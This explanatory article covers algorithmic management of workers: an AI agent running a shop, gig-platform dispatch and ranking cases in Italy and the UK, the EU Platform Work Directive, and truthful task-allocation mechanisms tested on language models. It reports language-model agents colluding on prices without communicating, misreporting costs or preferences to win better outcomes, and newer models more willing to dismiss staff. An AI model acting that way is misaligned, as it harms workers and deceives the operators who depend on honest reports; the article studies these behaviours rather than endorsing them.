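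Claude and Gemini come from different developers, so the leniency probably doesn't come from one company's training. But Andon Labs set up both businesses, and a weakness in how it stores the agents' memories could affect both. Andon Labs also benefits from publicity. Barmann calls the shop a marketing tool and suspects that people led Luna to the dismissal. However, a company that wanted to advertise its agent would be unlikely to publish so many of the agent's mistakes.

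The staff's situation was also unusual, because their pay was guaranteed and their employers were running an experiment. One employee told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried about the shop's losses than about the dismissal. Employees whose wages depended on the shop's sales might have complained about colleagues' absences much earlier.

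Newer models may fail in the opposite way. Petersson told Inc. that developers increasingly train models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and the replays partly support this, since the more capable models were generally more willing to dismiss staff. A manager that relentlessly pursued profit would cover every shift, but might do so by refusing leave that someone badly needed.

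## Delivery and ride-hailing apps, and the European law on their algorithms

Delivery and ride-hailing apps assign work to far more people than Luna, which manages about three. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the European Union work through apps. Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire workers, give them jobs, set their pay and dismiss them. Italian authorities have penalised two delivery companies over their algorithms, and the EU has passed a law on such systems.

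### How an app picks a driver

The simplest rule gives each job to the nearest free worker. Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery company Glovo, said in 2019 that its algorithm tended to do this, with some adjustments, according to *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021) from the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. By 2023, Foodinho's list of factors included the courier's vehicle, other orders from the same shop, the cash the courier was carrying and the state of their phone's battery, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024).

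The nearest driver may not be the best choice if that driver is likely to refuse, or if a better job is about to come up nearby. A more advanced system can score each possible match. In simplified form:

score = p × (m − w × t + V_end − V_now)

Here p is the chance that the driver accepts, which the system can estimate from their past answers. m is the company's margin on the trip, t is the predicted time until pickup, and w is the company's estimate of what each minute of the passenger's waiting costs it. V_now is what the company expects to gain from keeping the driver free where they are, and V_end is what it expects to gain from having them free at the destination after the trip. In 2018, engineers at the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi published a method that learns values like V_now and V_end from past trips, then picks the best set of matches for all the waiting drivers and passengers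 at once.

Suppose Asha and Ben drive for a ride-hailing app. A trip has a margin of £6, each minute of waiting costs £0.20, and an available driver at the destination is worth £4. Asha is 3 minutes from the passenger, but she is near an airport where a flight is about to land, so keeping her available is worth £5. Ben is 6 minutes away on a quiet street, where an available driver is worth £2.

| | Asha | Ben |
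|---|---|---|
| Both 90% likely to accept | 0.9 × (6 − 0.6 + 4 − 5) = 3.96 | 0.9 × (6 − 1.2 + 4 − 2) = 6.12 |
| Ben only 50% likely to accept | 3.96 | 0.5 × (6 − 1.2 + 4 − 2) = 3.40 |

Ben gets the trip although he is further away, unless he has a history of refusing trips, in which case Asha gets it.

The formula includes the passenger's waiting time but not the driver's. If the flight is late, Asha may sit unpaid for an hour because the system rated her too valuable to send elsewhere. A company that pays only for trips has little financial reason to count that hour.

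Rules like these apply to everyone equally but can still burden some workers more than others. An app that considers a courier's phone battery will tend to send fewer orders to couriers who can't afford a new phone, and one that considers past refusals will tend to send fewer to parents who often turn down late trips.

### Illness and strikes in Deliveroo's ranking

On 31 December 2020, a court in Bologna ruled on how Deliveroo's Italian company had decided which riders could book work first, in a case brought by three trade unions. Until November 2020, riders booked their working sessions at the start of each week, some from 11:00, others from 15:00 and the rest from 17:00 (Fava, 2021, *L’ordinanza del Tribunale di Bologna in merito alla possibile discriminatorietà dell’algoritmo*). Riders with the highest scores for reliability and participation chose first, according to iRel's *Italy,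 Order of the Court of Bologna*. Participation meant working at peak times.

Suppose Asha and Ben ride for a company with a similar system. Each books ten sessions and misses two, Asha because she has flu and Ben because he oversleeps. If reliability is the share of booked sessions that a rider attends, both score 80%. The next week, both have to book late, when the busiest sessions may already be full. Not working those sessions lowers their participation, so they may have to book late again the week after. Asha could lose good shifts for some time because she had flu once.

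According to DP Tribune's *Italian court rules against ‘discriminatory’ Deliveroo rider ranking algorithm*, the court found the ranking discriminatory because it treated legally protected reasons for not working, such as illness or a strike, the same as trivial ones. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Deliveroo had made exceptions for some accidents and for faults in its app, so the court concluded that it had deliberately chosen to ignore all other reasons.

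The court ordered Deliveroo to change the algorithm, publicise the decision and pay €50,000, according to IOE's *Italy*. Deliveroo objected that it no longer used the system and that the trial had not produced any actual case of discrimination. Such a case would have shown how much harm the ranking did, but the rule was simple enough to describe in court, so the unions could use it alone to show how the ranking would treat a sick rider.

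Excusing illness also has a drawback for the platform. A rider who overslept has a reason to claim illness, so the platform must either trust riders who say they were ill or ask them for proof.

### Foodinho's excellence score

Foodinho also used a score to decide which couriers could book first. The factors changed between the Garante's two investigations:

| Factor | Italy, 2019 | Florence, 2023 |
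|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 10% | 45% |
| Work at busy times | 35% | 17% |
| Customers' ratings | 15% | 33% |
| Shops' and restaurants' ratings | 5% | not used |
| Productivity | 35% | not used |
| Missing booked slots | not listed | 5% |

In 2023, each factor ran from 0 to 5, and the system stretched the scores to fill this range, so small differences between couriers could become large ones. If the worst courier in the city scored 4 and the best scored 5, the worst courier's score became 0 and the best courier's stayed at 5.

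Suppose Asha has the best customer ratings in Florence and never misses a slot, but she delivers a middling number of orders and can't work on weekend evenings because of her children. Her score is 0.45 × 2.5 for orders, plus 0.17 × 0 for busy slots, 0.33 × 5 for ratings and 0.05 × 5 for reliability, or about 3.0. Ben has middling ratings but the top score on everything else, so he gets about 4.2 and books before her. The busy slots were usually Saturday and Sunday dinner times, which made them hard for many parents to work.

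In some ways this score was more lenient than Deliveroo's. Foodinho said couriers could cancel a slot up to a minute before it began without penalty, and the score covered the last 28 days on which they had used the app, not the last 28 calendar days. A courier with flu could therefore cancel and rest without much effect on the score. In 2019, the company also said it left some slots open to everyone, so that new couriers would not be held back too much by having no record.

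The Garante objected mostly to what couriers weren't told and couldn't challenge. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to make automated decisions that are necessary for a contract if it lets people ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. According to the Garante's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*, Foodinho did not provide these safeguards for its score or for Jarvis, its order-assignment system. It also failed to tell couriers about the scoring or assess the risks beforehand. In 2021, the Garante fined the company €2.6 million and ordered it to add the safeguards and regularly check the algorithms for accuracy and fairness. JD Supra reports that the Garante also fined Deliveroo €2.5 million over its order and shift algorithms.

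The second investigation followed a Foodinho courier's death in a road accident during a delivery in October 2022. The company's system automatically sent a message to his account saying that the account had been deactivated. Foodinho said that an employee had closed the account so that nobody else could use it, and that the message was a mistake.

The inspectors found that Foodinho had made no significant changes since the first fine. The company argued that its decisions were not fully automated, because staff reviewed account closures and sometimes added places to a time slot. Adding places helps couriers at the bottom of the ranking, but it doesn't let anyone correct an unfair score.

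In November 2024, the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million, or about €137 for each of the 36,545 couriers who were active in 2022. It again ordered human intervention, this time specifying that the staff responsible must be trained and able to ignore the algorithm's output. Foodinho also had to stop processing couriers' facial recognition data, stop tracking their location when the app was in the background, and check that customers' ratings were not discriminatory. It was also ordered to obey an Italian law that forbids platforms from excluding couriers, or giving them fewer chances to work, for declining jobs. Foodinho asked for more time and got another 90 days, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre.

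### Uber's pay after dynamic pricing

Until early 2023, Uber calculated fares in London from time and distance and kept 25%. It then switched to "dynamic pricing", under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately and the driver can't see the fare. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used Uber's records to measure what changed for drivers.

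The records came from requests under data protection law, which lets people ask a company for the data it holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, collected the data of 258 UK drivers who volunteered. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

| Average pay, in real terms | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per hour, including waiting for trips | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
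| Per hour, excluding waiting for trips | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

These figures do not deduct fuel, insurance or other costs. Uber pays only for the time drivers spend on a trip or on the way to a passenger, but a British employment tribunal decided that waiting for trips is also work, and the Supreme Court agreed in 2021.

Dividing the first row by the second suggests that drivers were paid for roughly 60% of their time before the change and 53% after it. Most of the fall in hourly pay therefore came from longer waits. The drivers whom the researchers consulted blamed the longer waits on Uber's recruitment of new drivers, and one said that drivers have costs while Uber has none.

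Uber's average cut stayed at 25%, as the company had said, but the median rose to 29%. Uber took a larger share of the fare on expensive trips, sometimes over half, and lost money on some others. In the United States, passengers paid an average of $24.71 per ride and drivers received $13.60 plus tips, according to *FairFare* (2025), which covers 76,625 rides by 45 drivers. Before tips, drivers received 55% of what passengers paid, but the rest includes fees as well as Uber's cut.

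The change also affected drivers unequally. Of the 114 drivers who worked throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before, and the researchers found no clear difference in their hours or experience. Average hourly pay for the 114 drivers fell from £18.52 to £17.07. This is a drop of 8%, compared with 14% for all drivers, but Binns and colleagues call it the larger drop, perhaps because they adjusted only one set of figures for inflation.

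The claim that pay became less predictable is weaker. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested them on later years, scoring them on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, but one trained on 2022 failed completely on 2023. But a model trained on 2019 scored 0.83 on 2024, long after dynamic pricing began. If Uber had made drivers' old knowledge useless, that model should have failed too. Uber changed how it recorded fares in February 2022, which may have made that year's data a poor guide to later years.

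Binns and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing, since passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed. The 258 drivers are a small fraction of the roughly 100,000 in the UK, and those with complaints may have been more likely to volunteer. Uber told TaxiPoint, in *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), that it did not recognise the figures. It said UK drivers had earned over £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier, and received a weekly breakdown of their own and Uber's shares. But total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls, if more people drive or drivers work longer. Uber could answer the study directly by publishing average pay per hour logged in, which it has the data to do.

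### How workers respond

Some drivers try to raise prices by logging off together. Fares go up when there are many passengers and few available drivers, so the drivers create a shortage and return once the price has risen. *Hands on the Wheel* (2017), by Mareike Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson, describes this tactic using interviews with Uber drivers and posts on a drivers' forum. This evidence shows that the tactic exists, but not how common it is. It is hard to sustain because anyone who stays online while the others log off is likely to get the next trip.

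Dynamic pricing may also have made the tactic less rewarding. When Uber kept a fixed 25% of each fare, pushing a fare from £20 to £30 raised the driver's pay from £15 to £22.50. If Uber keeps half of the £30, the driver still gets £15.

Declining badly paid jobs takes less coordination, though it works better when many workers do it. In the United States, a Facebook group called #DeclineNow urged couriers for the delivery company DoorDash to refuse any order paying less than $7. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the group had about 40,000 members. DoorDash had more than a million couriers, so at most about 4% were members, and not every member would have followed the advice.

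Many workers may accept poor offers because they fear what the app will do if they refuse. A driver told Binns and colleagues that after a quiet spell, the natural reaction was to wonder, "is it because I just rejected two just now?" The drivers whose pay had held up accepted slightly more trips than the others. Uber's system may have favoured them, or they may just have been getting better offers.

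Drivers can also use several apps at once and take the best offer. A single company's records can't show how common this is, because they leave out what drivers do on other apps. If a driver left Uber's app on while working for a competitor, the Oxford study would have counted that time as unpaid waiting.

These tactics make drivers' behaviour harder to interpret. A driver may refuse a job because the pay is too low, because they are busy on another app or because a group of drivers has agreed to refuse, and a dispatch system that learns from refusals can easily mistake one reason for another.

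### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers automated systems that make or support decisions about who gets which job, what it pays, when people work and whether they keep their accounts. Most of its rules on algorithms also protect the self-employed, which matters because platforms usually treat drivers and couriers as freelancers.

Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers which decisions the systems make or support, what data they use, and the "main parameters" with their relative importance. Platforms must also explain how a worker's behaviour affects the decisions. Workers get a short version by their first working day and can ask for a detailed one. Their representatives also get the detailed version.

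Under Article 10, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment, at least every two years, and must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. The staff who oversee the systems must have the authority to override them. Only a person may decide to suspend or close an account.

Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation of any automated decision and to a human review of it, with a written reply within two weeks. If the decision violated their rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

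Article 7 bars the platform from processing data about a worker's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, and from collecting data while the worker is not working or offering to work. The platform also can't use data to predict whether somebody will join a union or a strike.

These rules would have helped more in some of the earlier cases than in others. Deliveroo's riders mainly needed a chance to challenge how the ranking treated illness, and the two-yearly evaluation would have given their representatives one. Human review suits decisions such as Foodinho's account closures, where two weeks is a tolerable wait, but is much less useful for a single job offer that expires in seconds. Drivers like Uber's would learn what affects their pay, but the directive does not require a platform to reveal its cut of each fare. According to Binns and colleagues, a Colorado law requires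 platforms to show drivers fare information before they accept a ride.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three countries, all of these except Lithuania. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

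In Germany, the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, was still asking the federal government for a draft bill this autumn (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*). The Bundesrat suggested going further than the directive by making food delivery platforms employ their couriers directly. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear other countries will use the new laws to weaken existing protections. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*).

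The delay matters to workers because a directive generally does not bind private companies until a country turns it into national law. Couriers in Berlin can't yet demand the main parameters under the directive, but the GDPR applies directly and already gives them some of the same rights.

### Task allocation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for any employer, not just platforms. Its list of high-risk uses includes using AI to "allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". Developers of such systems will have to manage the risks, test for accuracy and make human oversight possible, and employers will have to tell workers before using them. The duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

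The wording may not cover every system that assigns work. A system that sends each order to the nearest courier arguably uses neither behaviour nor personal traits, while one that considers past refusals clearly uses behaviour. A handwritten formula, which Deliveroo's ranking may have been, might not count as AI. The Platform Work Directive avoids that question by covering any automated system.

### Disclosing a rule that software has learned

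Foodinho could fully disclose how it scored couriers because the score combined four factors with fixed weights. A courier who knew the weights could work out how much taking a weekend off would lower their score. Software that learns from data may have no fixed list of factors and weights to disclose.

Suppose a passenger pays £20 for a trip, and the system learns how likely Asha and Ben are to accept different offers. It then chooses the offer with the highest expected margin for the company:

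| Offer to the driver | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| £12 | 90% × £8 = £7.20 | 50% × £8 = £4.00 |
| £14 | 95% × £6 = £5.70 | 90% × £6 = £5.40 |

The system offers Asha £12 and Ben £14 for the same trip, because she has been more willing to accept low offers. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, argues that dynamic pay works this way, by continually testing what rates workers will accept. Binns and colleagues quote Uber's chief executive telling investors that the company wants to offer "the right trip at the right price to the right driver", but they did not test whether Uber pays two drivers differently for the same trip.

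The company could truthfully tell Asha in a notice that her offers depend on the fare, the distance and her past answers. Article 9 should also make it explain that accepting low offers can lead to more of them. But nobody wrote that pattern into the system, so the company may not know about it unless it has looked. The directive also requires platforms to list what a decision-making system takes into account, but not to state the system's objective. Two apps could give the same list with the same weights even if one's objective was to shorten passengers' waits and the other's was to lower drivers' pay.

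Stating a factor's average importance can also hide its effect on a few people. If a flat phone battery decides one assignment in a hundred, it will rank near the bottom of any list of factors ordered by average importance, even if nearly all those assignments involve the same few couriers.

The company may not even understand simpler parts of its own software. In 2023, the Garante's inspectors found a "rating" for each courier in Foodinho's app, and the company at first said it did not know what this meant. It later explained that the rating was left over from an old version and was 4.5 for everybody. The rating seems to have been harmless, but the Garante treated the company's ignorance as serious negligence.

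For a learned system, a better test is to change one fact and see whether the decision changes. A platform could rerun a month of past offers with Ben's refusals removed and see whether his pay changes, much as researchers used language models' choices to work out how the models weigh a worker's enjoyment. The directive's two-yearly evaluation would be a good time to do this. Workers can't run such a test because they don't have the software, but they can pool their records and compare outcomes. In the Oxford study, this took two years of collaboration with an organisation that had already persuaded drivers to share their data.

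Platforms often object that disclosure exposes trade secrets and helps workers game the system. The second objection is sometimes right, since a courier who knew exactly how the app detects shared accounts could avoid detection. But if couriers learn that weekend evenings count for 17% of their score and work more of them, they are doing what the score was meant to encourage. Pay is a harder case. The company does lose money if Asha discovers that refusing £12 would get her £14, but that is hardly a reason for the law to let it keep the rule secret.

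## Getting workers to report their costs truthfully

Platforms keep their rules secret partly because workers who know a rule may exploit it. Economists who study *mechanism design* instead look for rules that nobody can exploit, which an operator could safely publish. If an allocator used such a rule, workers would do best by reporting their true costs.

Nisan and Ronen posed this problem for task assignment in *Algorithmic mechanism design* (1999; journal version 2001). An allocator wants to keep the heaviest load low, but only the workers know how long each task would take them, and each wants the most pay for the least work, regardless of the heaviest load. The workers in the original problem are machines with selfish owners, so the problem fits AI agents at least as well as people.

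A mechanism has a rule for assigning tasks and a rule for paying workers, both based on what the workers report. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023), in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*, define a worker's gain as their payment minus the time their tasks really take. Write t for a worker's true times, t′ for any false report and r for whatever the others report. The mechanism is *truthful* if, for every worker and all values of t, t′ and r,

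gain from reporting t ≥ gain from reporting t′, when the others report r

Honesty therefore has to be a best reply even when everybody else is lying.

### Paying the next-lowest report

The best-known truthful mechanism is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule (VCG). When doing one task makes no other task easier or harder, the allocator gives each task to whoever reports the lowest cost and pays them the next-lowest reported cost. The table shows this for Asha's team, with pay measured in hours, so a payment of 4 exactly makes up for 4 hours of work.

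| Task | Winner | Winner's cost | Next-lowest report | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | AI agent | 1 | 4 (Asha) | 4 | 3 |
| Checking | Asha | 3 | 4 (Ben) | 4 | 1 |
| Customer calls | Asha | 2 | 4 (Ben) | 4 | 2 |
| Data work | AI agent | 1 | 6 (Asha and Ben) | 6 | 5 |
| Total | | 7 | | 18 | 11 |

Without payments, Asha could get out of the checking by claiming it takes her 5 hours. With payments, she can still do that, but she gives up a profit of 1. If she claims 3.9 hours, she keeps the task and still receives 4, so she gains nothing. Understating doesn't help either. If Ben claims he can do the checking in 2 hours, he wins the task but is paid only 3, Asha's cost, for 4 hours of work.

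Reporting the true cost is a best reply to whatever others report. For any task, let c be a worker's true cost and p the lowest cost that anybody else reports. The worker wins by reporting less than p and then receives p, so they gain p − c if they win and 0 if they lose. Their report can change whether they win, but it can't change p. If c is below p, they want to win, and reporting c wins. If c is above p, they want to lose, and reporting c loses. If c equals p, they gain nothing either way.

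VCG also has a general form for tasks that affect one another. It pays a worker the lowest total cost at which the others could do all the tasks without that worker, minus the others' cost in the chosen assignment. Without Asha, Ben would spend 8 hours on the checking and the calls and the agent would spend 2 on the rest, for a total of 10. With her, the others spend 2, so she receives 10 − 2 = 8, the same as in the table. Her report doesn't affect the 10, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) identifies this independence as the property that makes VCG truthful.

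Getting truthful reports costs the operator an extra 11, because an operator who already knew everyone's costs could get the work done for 7 instead of 18. Nearly half of that 11 is profit on the data work, where the agent has no serious rival. If Ben left, there would be no next-lowest report for the checking, so the operator would have to set a maximum price in advance.

Asha still has the heaviest load, at 5 hours, while Ben has none. But the payments make this division envy-free, meaning that no worker would prefer another's tasks and pay to their own. Ben would need 8 hours to do Asha's tasks for her pay of 8, so he would be no better off. Asha would need 10 hours to earn the agent's 10. Under VCG, the same holds for any set of separate tasks, because each task pays no more than the number of hours any other worker would need for it. An operator might still want to give Asha a lighter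 load, either to finish sooner or because extra pay wouldn't make her less tired.

### Truthfulness against an even load

Since payments can make workers honest about the lowest total, an operator might hope that other payments would make them honest about the lightest heaviest load. They can't, even in this small team. Suppose Asha and the agent have their usual times, but the allocator doesn't know which of two versions of Ben it is dealing with:

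| | Checking | Calls | Ben's task under the lightest heaviest load | Heaviest load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Ben | 2.5 hours | 1 hour | Checking | 2.5 |
| Slow Ben | 4 hours | 3 hours | Calls | 3 |

If Ben is fast, he could claim to be slow and get the calls, which would save him 1.5 hours. He has no reason to lie only if the checking pays at least 1.5 more than the calls. If Ben is slow, he could claim to be fast and get the checking, which would take him only 1 hour longer than the calls. He has no reason to lie only if the checking pays at most 1 more. No payments satisfy both conditions.

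An operator can at best get close to the lowest possible heaviest load. Computer scientists measure closeness by dividing the mechanism's heaviest load by that minimum, and judge a mechanism by its worst ratio over all possible working times. VCG's ratio is 5/4 in Asha's team, but it can be far worse. Suppose ten workers share ten tasks, and each task takes an hour for everyone except one worker, who needs 59 minutes for each. VCG gives that worker every task, so the work takes nearly ten hours, when the team could have finished in one hour by doing one task each.

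With n workers, VCG's ratio is at most n. If the schedule with the smallest heaviest load gives no worker more than L hours, its total is at most n × L. VCG chooses the schedule with the lowest total, so its total, and therefore its heaviest load, is also at most n × L. Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic (non-random) truthful mechanism could guarantee a ratio below n, but they proved only that none could guarantee one below 2. Over the next two decades, other researchers raised this lower bound to 2.41, 2.61, 2.75 and 3, and then to a figure that grows with the square root of n.

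Christodoulou and colleagues proved the full conjecture. They consider tasks that only two workers can do in a reasonable time, and picture each task as a line joining those two workers. Every such task has a threshold: one of the two workers gets it if they report less than a certain time, and the other gets it if they report more. The proof shows that any truthful mechanism with a ratio of at most n must have a bad case of the following kind, at least approximately:

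1. One central worker shares a task with each of the n − 1 others, and each of the others would need z hours for theirs.
2. The central worker's thresholds for these tasks add up to at least (n − 1) × z hours.
3. The central worker still gets all the tasks when their times are just below the thresholds, so they work about (n − 1) × z hours.
4. The researchers add one more task, which takes the central worker z hours and which nobody else can reasonably do. The central worker now works about n × z hours.

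If the others had done the shared tasks, everybody would have worked z hours. The ratio can therefore be made arbitrarily close to n.

The theorem holds regardless of computing time, so a faster computer or a more capable AI system can't get around it. But it concerns the worst case, which a real team may never come near. The same paper cites a result that VCG's ratio grows much more slowly than n when workers' times are random and meet certain symmetry conditions. It also cites a truthful mechanism with a ratio of 2 for tasks that take each worker either a "low" or a "high" time.

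Randomised mechanisms can guarantee a ratio below n. One kind picks at random from a set of truthful rules, so honesty is best whichever rule is picked, and it guarantees a ratio of 0.837n. Another kind makes honesty best only on average and guarantees a ratio of (n + 5)/2. No randomised truthful mechanism can guarantee a ratio below 2 − 1/n.

| Workers | Best deterministic guarantee | Random draw from truthful rules | Truthful on average | Limit for any randomised rule |
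|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.4 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 83.7 | 52.5 | 1.99 |

Randomness barely helps with a team of three but could help enormously with a hundred workers, although the known mechanisms are far from the limit.

The conflict disappears if workers differ only in overall speed, so that someone twice as fast at one task is twice as fast at all of them. Each worker then has one private number instead of one per task, and a truthful mechanism can make the heaviest load as light as possible. Some markets for AI work have this simpler form. *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a mechanism called STAR, which assigns the steps of a job to companies that run AI models. The amount of computing in each step is public, and each company reports only its cost per unit. Reporting a higher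 cost never gets a company more work, which makes it possible to set payments so that truthful reporting is each company's best choice. STAR aims for low payments, though, and does nothing to even out the load.

An allocator can also avoid the theorem's limit by paying after the work is done. Nisan and Ronen call this a mechanism with verification, and they found one that makes the heaviest load as small as possible, although computing the assignment can take impractically long. The allocator can reimburse workers for the hours they actually spent and add a bonus that shrinks as the heaviest load grows, so that workers share the operator's interest in keeping that load small. This suits AI agents, whose running times a computer can log, better than people, whose hours are harder to verify.

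### What breaks the guarantee

A truthful mechanism removes a worker's reason to lie alone, but two workers can still gain by lying together. If Ben claims 10 hours each for the checking and the calls, Asha receives 10 for the checking and 6 for the calls (the 6 comes from the agent's report), for a total of 16 instead of 8. Ben loses nothing because he wouldn't have won either task, and Asha can give him half of the extra 8. Someone who owns several AI agents could do the same by entering them as rivals.

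AI agents may not need an agreement to collude. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, describes language models that came to set prices above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to collude and they did not communicate. They arrived at these prices by learning from one another's behaviour. The usual definitions of a collusion-proof mechanism don't cover this kind of collusion, and stopping the agents from exchanging messages would not prevent it.

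Fixed wages remove the payments, so Asha and Ben both have a reason to exaggerate their hours. Without payments, a rule can be truthful only if workers can't avoid work by changing their reports. The allocator can still let people choose. If Asha picks one of the two human tasks and Ben gets the other, she has no reason to misstate her preference. She picks the calls, and the team gets the 8-hour assignment. Both tasks take Ben 4 hours, so if he picks first, he may well take the calls and leave Asha with the checking. The allocator learns which task each person prefers but not by how much, so it can't tell who should go first.

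Workers also may not know their own costs. Suppose Asha honestly expects the checking to take 3 hours, but it takes 5. She receives 4 and loses 1. An allocator that always picks the lowest report will tend to pick people who underestimate, and people who lose money this way will start adding a margin to their reports.

An AI agent's cost may depend on its prompt. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, for such agents, some combination of prompts leaves at least one agent better off lying, whatever the payments. It calls this an incompatibility between VCG and language models. For example, an agent might estimate 1 hour for the data work under a prompt that asks for a quick job, then take 7 hours under one that asks for great care, for a payment of 6. The theorem doesn't show that such combinations are common. An owner can avoid the obvious ones by having the agent estimate and work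 under the same prompt.

VCG as described so far also assumes that the winner does the job properly. Suppose a finished job is worth €100. One agent has an 80% chance of success and costs €30, so it is worth €50 on average. Another has a 60% chance and costs €20, so it is worth €40. If the second agent claims to be certain of success, it looks worth €80 and wins. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) therefore ranks agents by their claims but bases the payment on an evaluator's judgment of the finished work.

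Sometimes checking the work is expensive. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) considers workers who label images and could lie, or answer at random without looking. Its method pays workers according to how their answers compare, and learns over time how little it can pay without tempting anyone to cheat. The total excess cost grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. The guarantee holds with high probability, provided workers expect the others to be honest and care only about the current round.

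Finally, the operator may cheat. Bids under VCG are normally sealed, so the operator could tell Asha that the next-lowest report was 3.1 and keep the difference. Once she suspects this, she has a reason to report more than 3. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* lists a "trilemma" found by the economists Akbarpour and Li among the field's main recent results. Roughly, an auction designed for the best price can't be sealed, truthful and safe from a cheating auctioneer all at once. The operator can avoid the problem by using open bids instead of sealed ones. It could also publish all the reports after each round so that workers can recompute the payments, but then Asha and Ben could more easily enforce a secret deal.

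An operator that follows the rule can still use workers' reports to lower their pay later. If Asha reports 3 hours for the checking and the operator then caps the price for it at 3.2, she earns 0.8 a day less because she reported honestly. The proof covers only a single round, so the operator would have to promise not to base future pay on past reports, and workers would have to believe that promise.

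### Whether language models take the honest option

Even a mechanism with none of these faults works only if the workers understand it. People often don't, and in 2026 several groups tested whether language models do.

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran sealed auctions in which three copies of a model bid for an item. Each copy had a private value for the item between $0 and $49. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value was always best. This auction applies VCG to buying an item instead of assigning work, and a buyer who bids too little corresponds to a worker who claims too many hours.

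Four older models bid too little on average, by $0.50 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) to $5.30 (Gemma 3 27B). The reason was usually in their written plans, which called for bidding just below their value to keep a profit. That strategy makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of its value whether winners paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

Two changes reduced the models' bidding errors. In the first, the price rose step by step and each bidder only had to say whether to stay in. The average error fell for every model, and Gemma's fell from $5.30 to $0.30. At each step, a bidder can see that staying in is safe while the price is below its value, without working out what the others might do. The second change kept the sealed bids but added a few sentences explaining that a bid decides whether the bidder wins, not what it pays. The average size of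 the errors fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking the models to think about what the other bidders would do raised it from $3.16 to $3.93.

Newer models mostly bid truthfully. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini bid their exact values. Claude Sonnet 5 did too under the usual wording, but when Zhu and colleagues described the same payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, its average error rose to $8.70. The model had written a correct proof, but for an auction in which winners pay their own bids and each of three bidders should bid two-thirds of their value. An operator could cause the same mistake by editing the wording of its rules.

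In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested rules that use no money, which makes the rules more relevant to salaried staff. Five agents ranked five places, such as jobs or schools, and a rule matched agents to places. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash and knew everybody's preferences, which made it as easy as possible for them to find a lie that would get them a better place. The researchers ran 100 trials of each setting.

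Under *random serial dictatorship*, agents choose in a random order. Under *deferred acceptance*, they apply first to their favourite place. Each place provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. Nothing is final until the rejections stop, so applying to a popular place first doesn't hurt an applicant's chances elsewhere. *Efficiency-adjusted* deferred acceptance drops some of the places' priorities to get applicants better matches, but applicants can sometimes gain by lying. *Top trading cycles* lets applicants swap their priorities.

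| Rule | Can a lie pay? | Honest language models | Honest people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted | Sometimes | 87% | about 70% |
| Top trading cycles | No | mostly 70–90% (Gemini) | 56–96% |

The figures for the two kinds of deferred acceptance are based on the same sets of preferences for people and models. The other comparisons are less exact because the instructions differed.

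Many agents also misreported their preferences under the "Boston" rule, which that city's schools once used, and those that did often got a better place. Under this rule, every acceptance is immediately final, so an applicant who is rejected by a popular first choice may find their second choice already full. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, misreporting often backfired. An employer whose staff have always answered honestly under an exploitable rule may therefore find that their AI assistants don't. Hoshino and colleagues also found the agents slightly less honest when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries.

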